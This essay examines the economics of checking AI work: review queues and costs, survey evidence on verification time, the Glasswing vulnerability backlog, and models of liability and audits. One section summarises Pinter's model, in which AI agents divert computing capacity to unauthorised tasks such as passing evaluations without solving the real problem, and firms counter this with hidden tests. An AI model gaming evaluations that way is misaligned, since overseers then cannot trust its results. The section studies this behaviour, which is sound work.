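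This suggests that checking can take a smaller share as organisations grow, but neither figure measures the best share. The formula comes from a professional convention about acceptable risk, fees reflect what companies agree to pay, and both leave out the cost of preparing the accounts.

Auditors also have to consider that people may adapt to their checks. Auditing standards require some unpredictability in how auditors look for fraud, since employees who know which transactions the auditor will examine can hide a false entry among those the auditor won't.

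## Human reviewers' time and the incentive to check too little

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's output before anyone uses it. This gives them two budgets, one for compute and one for reviewers' hours, and buying compute is usually much easier than finding qualified reviewers.

Suppose one engineer reviews the coding agent's changes and spends 15 minutes on each, so they can review 32 in an eight-hour day. If the agent submits 40 a day, the queue grows by eight a day, and after 20 working days the engineer is five days behind. A faster or cheaper agent would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of accepted changes.

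Delays grow even before the engineer reaches that limit, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer to read. In the standard queueing model, which assumes that arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average time from submission to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the number of changes the engineer can review in a day and λ is the number that arrive. A verdict takes an average of one working hour with 24 arrivals a day and a full working day with 31.

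### The cost of an accepted change

Automatic checks can save some of the engineer's time, by rejecting bad changes before anyone reads them or by making the remaining changes quicker to read. Let h be the reading time per change and w the value of an hour of the engineer's time. As before, s is the probability that the automatic checker accepts a change, and a is the probability that the change is correct and the checker accepts it. If the engineer reads only what the checker accepts and never makes a mistake, each accepted change costs

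(g + c + shw)/a

In the running example, g is $10, c is $20, s is 0.76 and a is 0.72. Without the automatic check, c is zero, s is 1 and a is 0.8. The table uses a value of $120 an hour for the engineer's time.

| Arrangement | Cost per accepted change | Engineer's time per accepted change | Accepted changes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer reads every change | $50 | 18.8 minutes | 26 |
| Automatic check first, then 15 minutes' reading | $73 | 15.8 minutes | 30 |
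| Automatic check first, then 5 minutes' reading | $52 | 5.3 minutes | 91 |

Filtering alone saves little time because most changes are correct and the engineer still reads three-quarters of them. It would pay for itself only if an hour of review were worth at least $600. If the checker also supplies test results and points out the risky lines, so that five minutes of reading is enough, that threshold falls to $130.

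If changes are waiting for review and each accepted one is worth $200, an hour of unaided review yields $600 after the cost of production, five times the engineer's hourly wage. In the third arrangement, an hour of review yields $1,800 after the costs of production and automatic checks.

The automatic check is also more valuable if the engineer makes mistakes. Suppose the engineer misses a fifth of the errors in the changes they read, and each missed error costs $1,000. The cost per correct change is then $100 without the automatic check and $84 with the filter. The third arrangement costs $63 if the engineer stays equally accurate, or $80 if reading faster makes them miss half of the errors.

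### Evidence on time spent checking

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort that people spend deciding whether they can rely on work they have partly delegated but remain responsible for. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Kansas Press Association, she argues that writers generally know when a draft is good enough, while checkers find it harder to know when to stop because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

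Some research Feigh cites suggests that quicker reading may be less accurate. Text that is easy to read seems more credible, and language models write fluently. In one study, seeing an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Another found that people were less likely to correct a mistake they had noticed if correcting it took more work.

Feigh also cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't, although they believed AI had made them faster. The 19% therefore includes writing prompts and waiting for answers as well as checking, and the tools were those of early 2025. Feigh acknowledges that other studies found gains in office work and that the evidence doesn't establish a universal verification "tax".

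Surveys of workers often combine checking with other tasks. In July 2026, Gaetano's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reported that verification was reducing the time AI saved. The same month, SUCCESS's *Is AI ‘Botsitting’ Eating the Time AI Was Supposed to Save?* described "botsitting", which means giving an AI tool context, checking its output and fixing its mistakes, so only part of it is checking. In a survey covered by Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI saves time, but most companies waste the gain, study shows* (2026), nearly half the respondents spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself, but directing AI is arguably part of production.

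Bramwell (2026), in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*, describes a report by Datarails, which sells software to finance teams. The report found that fact-checking AI was taking more of these teams' time, and that most chief financial officers didn't trust AI to produce material ready for a company's board.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, found that workers benefit unevenly. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These are people's own estimates, which the developer trial suggests can be badly wrong. The earlier estimate that labour spent on code review rose by 43% may be more reliable, because it comes from a study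 that tracked developers' activity on GitHub.

### A backlog of software flaws

Computer security has an unusually well-documented queue. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for open-source software, which anyone can use and which programmers called maintainers look after. On 2 November they stood as follows:

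| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers in a released version | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed about 6,000 findings after six months of scanning. At that pace, they would need roughly two and a half years to review the rest of the November list, which is still growing.

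*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count of 217 fixes, from an analyst at the security company VulnCheck. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because the lower one includes entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher one includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Even the higher count is under 2% of all findings, but most findings never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed 12% of those that did, and more fixes may follow because patches take time to write.

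Some of the work loses its value while it waits. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that between early September and early November, the number of findings rose by nearly 12,000 and the number marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. (The company sells vulnerability data and is a harsh critic of the project.)

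In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers reports that no person had reviewed. This shortens Anthropic's queue but moves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of these, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

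That is far worse than the 94% of findings that outside firms confirmed, but the two rates measure different things. The firms count a real bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. They had also reviewed only 17% of all findings, and curl is a single project. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search, checks each finding before reporting it, and includes evidence that maintainers can follow. Of its 120 findings, 80% now have fixes. The comparison suggests that checking before reporting helps, though careful checking is easier with 120 findings than with 38,000.

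Automating repairs would shorten the queue only if people could trust the repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged, and some patches passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Newer models may do better, but reviewers would still need a reliable way to tell a complete fix from a partial one.

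### When skipping the check is profitable

An organisation may also be tempted to save reviewers' time by releasing unchecked work, especially if other people bear most of the losses. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this temptation will grow. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear.

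What they call the verifiable share is the part of AI work that people can afford to verify. They divide all work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, and those too expensive to verify enter the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. Longer and more important tasks take more work to verify, but competition still pushes companies to automate them.

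A simple calculation shows why a firm might release unchecked work. Suppose an output is worth $100 to the firm, and a human check that catches every error costs $60. One output in 50 is wrong, and a wrong output costs the firm $1,000 and other people $9,000. The average gain per output, leaving out production costs, is:

| | Gain to the firm | Gain after everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | $80 | −$100 |
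| With the check | $40 | $40 |

The firm does better without the check, and a competitor that ran it would have to charge more or accept a lower profit. By Deming's rule, the check saves the firm money only if more than 6% of outputs are wrong. If L includes everyone's losses, the threshold falls to 0.6%.

Catalini and colleagues call the losses passed to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. Recorded output rises, so the economy appears to be doing well while the damage builds up unnoticed.

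### Whether people will remain the bottleneck

This argument depends on verification staying slow and expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect human expertise to become scarcer just as it becomes more valuable. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can later check it. Experts also help train the systems that replace them.

However, people can sometimes verify more AI work without spending more hours on it. Ruling out a given error rate by random sampling takes about as many hours for 10 million outputs as for 10,000. A proof checker can verify millions of lines while people read only the statement of the theorem. In the worked example, shorter reading times let one engineer approve three and a half times as many changes.

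These methods work best when outputs are alike, the specification clearly states everything the user wanted, and an occasional error is tolerable. The bottleneck is therefore likely to ease much sooner for that kind of work than for work where each output is different or a single error could be disastrous.

Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to check AI. The checker may have the same blind spots as the producer, so its approval can create false confidence and let shared errors spread. The measurements of correlated errors support this concern: a panel of nine language models was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

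Correlated errors make AI checks less valuable, but not worthless. The automated reviewer in the code example still catches most errors. False confidence arises when operators overestimate the checker's accuracy, which they can prevent by measuring it on a sample. Catalini and colleagues call for heavy investment in tools that help people verify more, so they don't treat people's current capacity to verify as fixed.

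### When every firm buys more verification

Firms that ignore other people's losses don't always buy too little verification, as Pinter (2026) shows in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the real problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the risk of a loss that hurts everyone. Each firm is too small to affect that risk noticeably, so its owner ignores the firm's contribution.

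Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make diversion less rewarding for the agent. In the model, verification at intensity s multiplies the weight the agent gives to the unauthorised task by e^(−s), and its cost is proportional to s². Each extra unit of verification therefore costs more than the last and has a smaller effect on the agent's incentive.

An owner who buys more verification gets more useful AI work and expects to hire workers to work alongside it at the current wage. But the total supply of workers is fixed, so when every firm does the same, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. This partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity, so each owner gets less from verification than expected.

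In Pinter's model, the economy could gain from either more or less verification. To illustrate, suppose the last dollar each owner spends on verification seems to return a dollar, but returns only 80 cents when all firms spend it. If there is no common risk, the economy would gain from slightly less verification. If the same dollar also prevents 50 cents of common losses, the total return is $1.30 and more verification would help. If it prevents only 10 cents, the total is 90 cents and less would still be better.

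Moving money from AI capacity to verification has a more definite effect. Extra capacity and extra verification both increase useful AI work, and at the owner's preferred split, the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. If all firms move a small sum from capacity to verification, useful work stays about the same at first, so the move doesn't push wages up. But agents divert less capacity, which lowers the common risk and encourages them to do more useful work, so people are better off overall.

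In this model, firms choose a checking share that is too low even when their total spending on verification isn't too low. The result applies to small shifts in an economy with one sector, and only when agents already divert some capacity. It also concerns agents that pursue the wrong goal, so it can't be used to work out how much firms should spend on catching honest mistakes.

### Liability, insurance and audits

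Governments can make firms consider other people's losses by requiring them to pay compensation. In the earlier example, full liability would raise the firm's own L from $1,000 to $10,000, and it would then choose to check. Partial compensation could be enough, since the check becomes worthwhile for the firm once victims recover about 22% of their losses. They may recover less than that if they can't trace the harm to an AI system or if each loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

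Liability also gives a firm too little reason to check when the possible loss is larger than everything the firm owns. Suppose an unchecked output has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage, an expected loss of $1,000. A firm with $1 million in assets can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $10 and it won't pay $60 for a check.

Compulsory insurance for the full amount would correct this if the premium reflected the risk. The insurer would charge at least $1,000 for an unchecked output and much less for a checked one, so the $60 check would clearly be worth buying. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring and guaranteeing AI outputs to become a valuable business. But insurers would need good estimates of error rates and catch rates, and rare disasters provide little data. If every firm paid the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to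 check.

A legal duty to audit doesn't depend on victims going to court or on insurers pricing the risk correctly. The main objection is that it also makes firms pay for checks where errors are harmless to others. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 outputs like those in the first example, but only 100 of them could hurt other people. Checking those 100 costs $6,000 and prevents an average of $20,000 in losses. Checking the other 900 costs $54,000 and prevents an average of only $18,000, so a duty to check everything would leave society $22,000 worse off than no checking at all.

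Liability is better targeted in principle, because a firm that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to check only the 100 risky outputs. In practice, liability can also add costs to harmless work, because a firm that can't predict how courts will rule may keep extra records, buy more insurance or check outputs that don't need checking.

Regulators can limit the waste by requiring audits only for dangerous uses, much as aviation rules are less strict for software whose failure would do little harm. Firms would then have a reason to describe risky uses as harmless, so auditors would also need to check a random sample of the uses that firms classify as safe.
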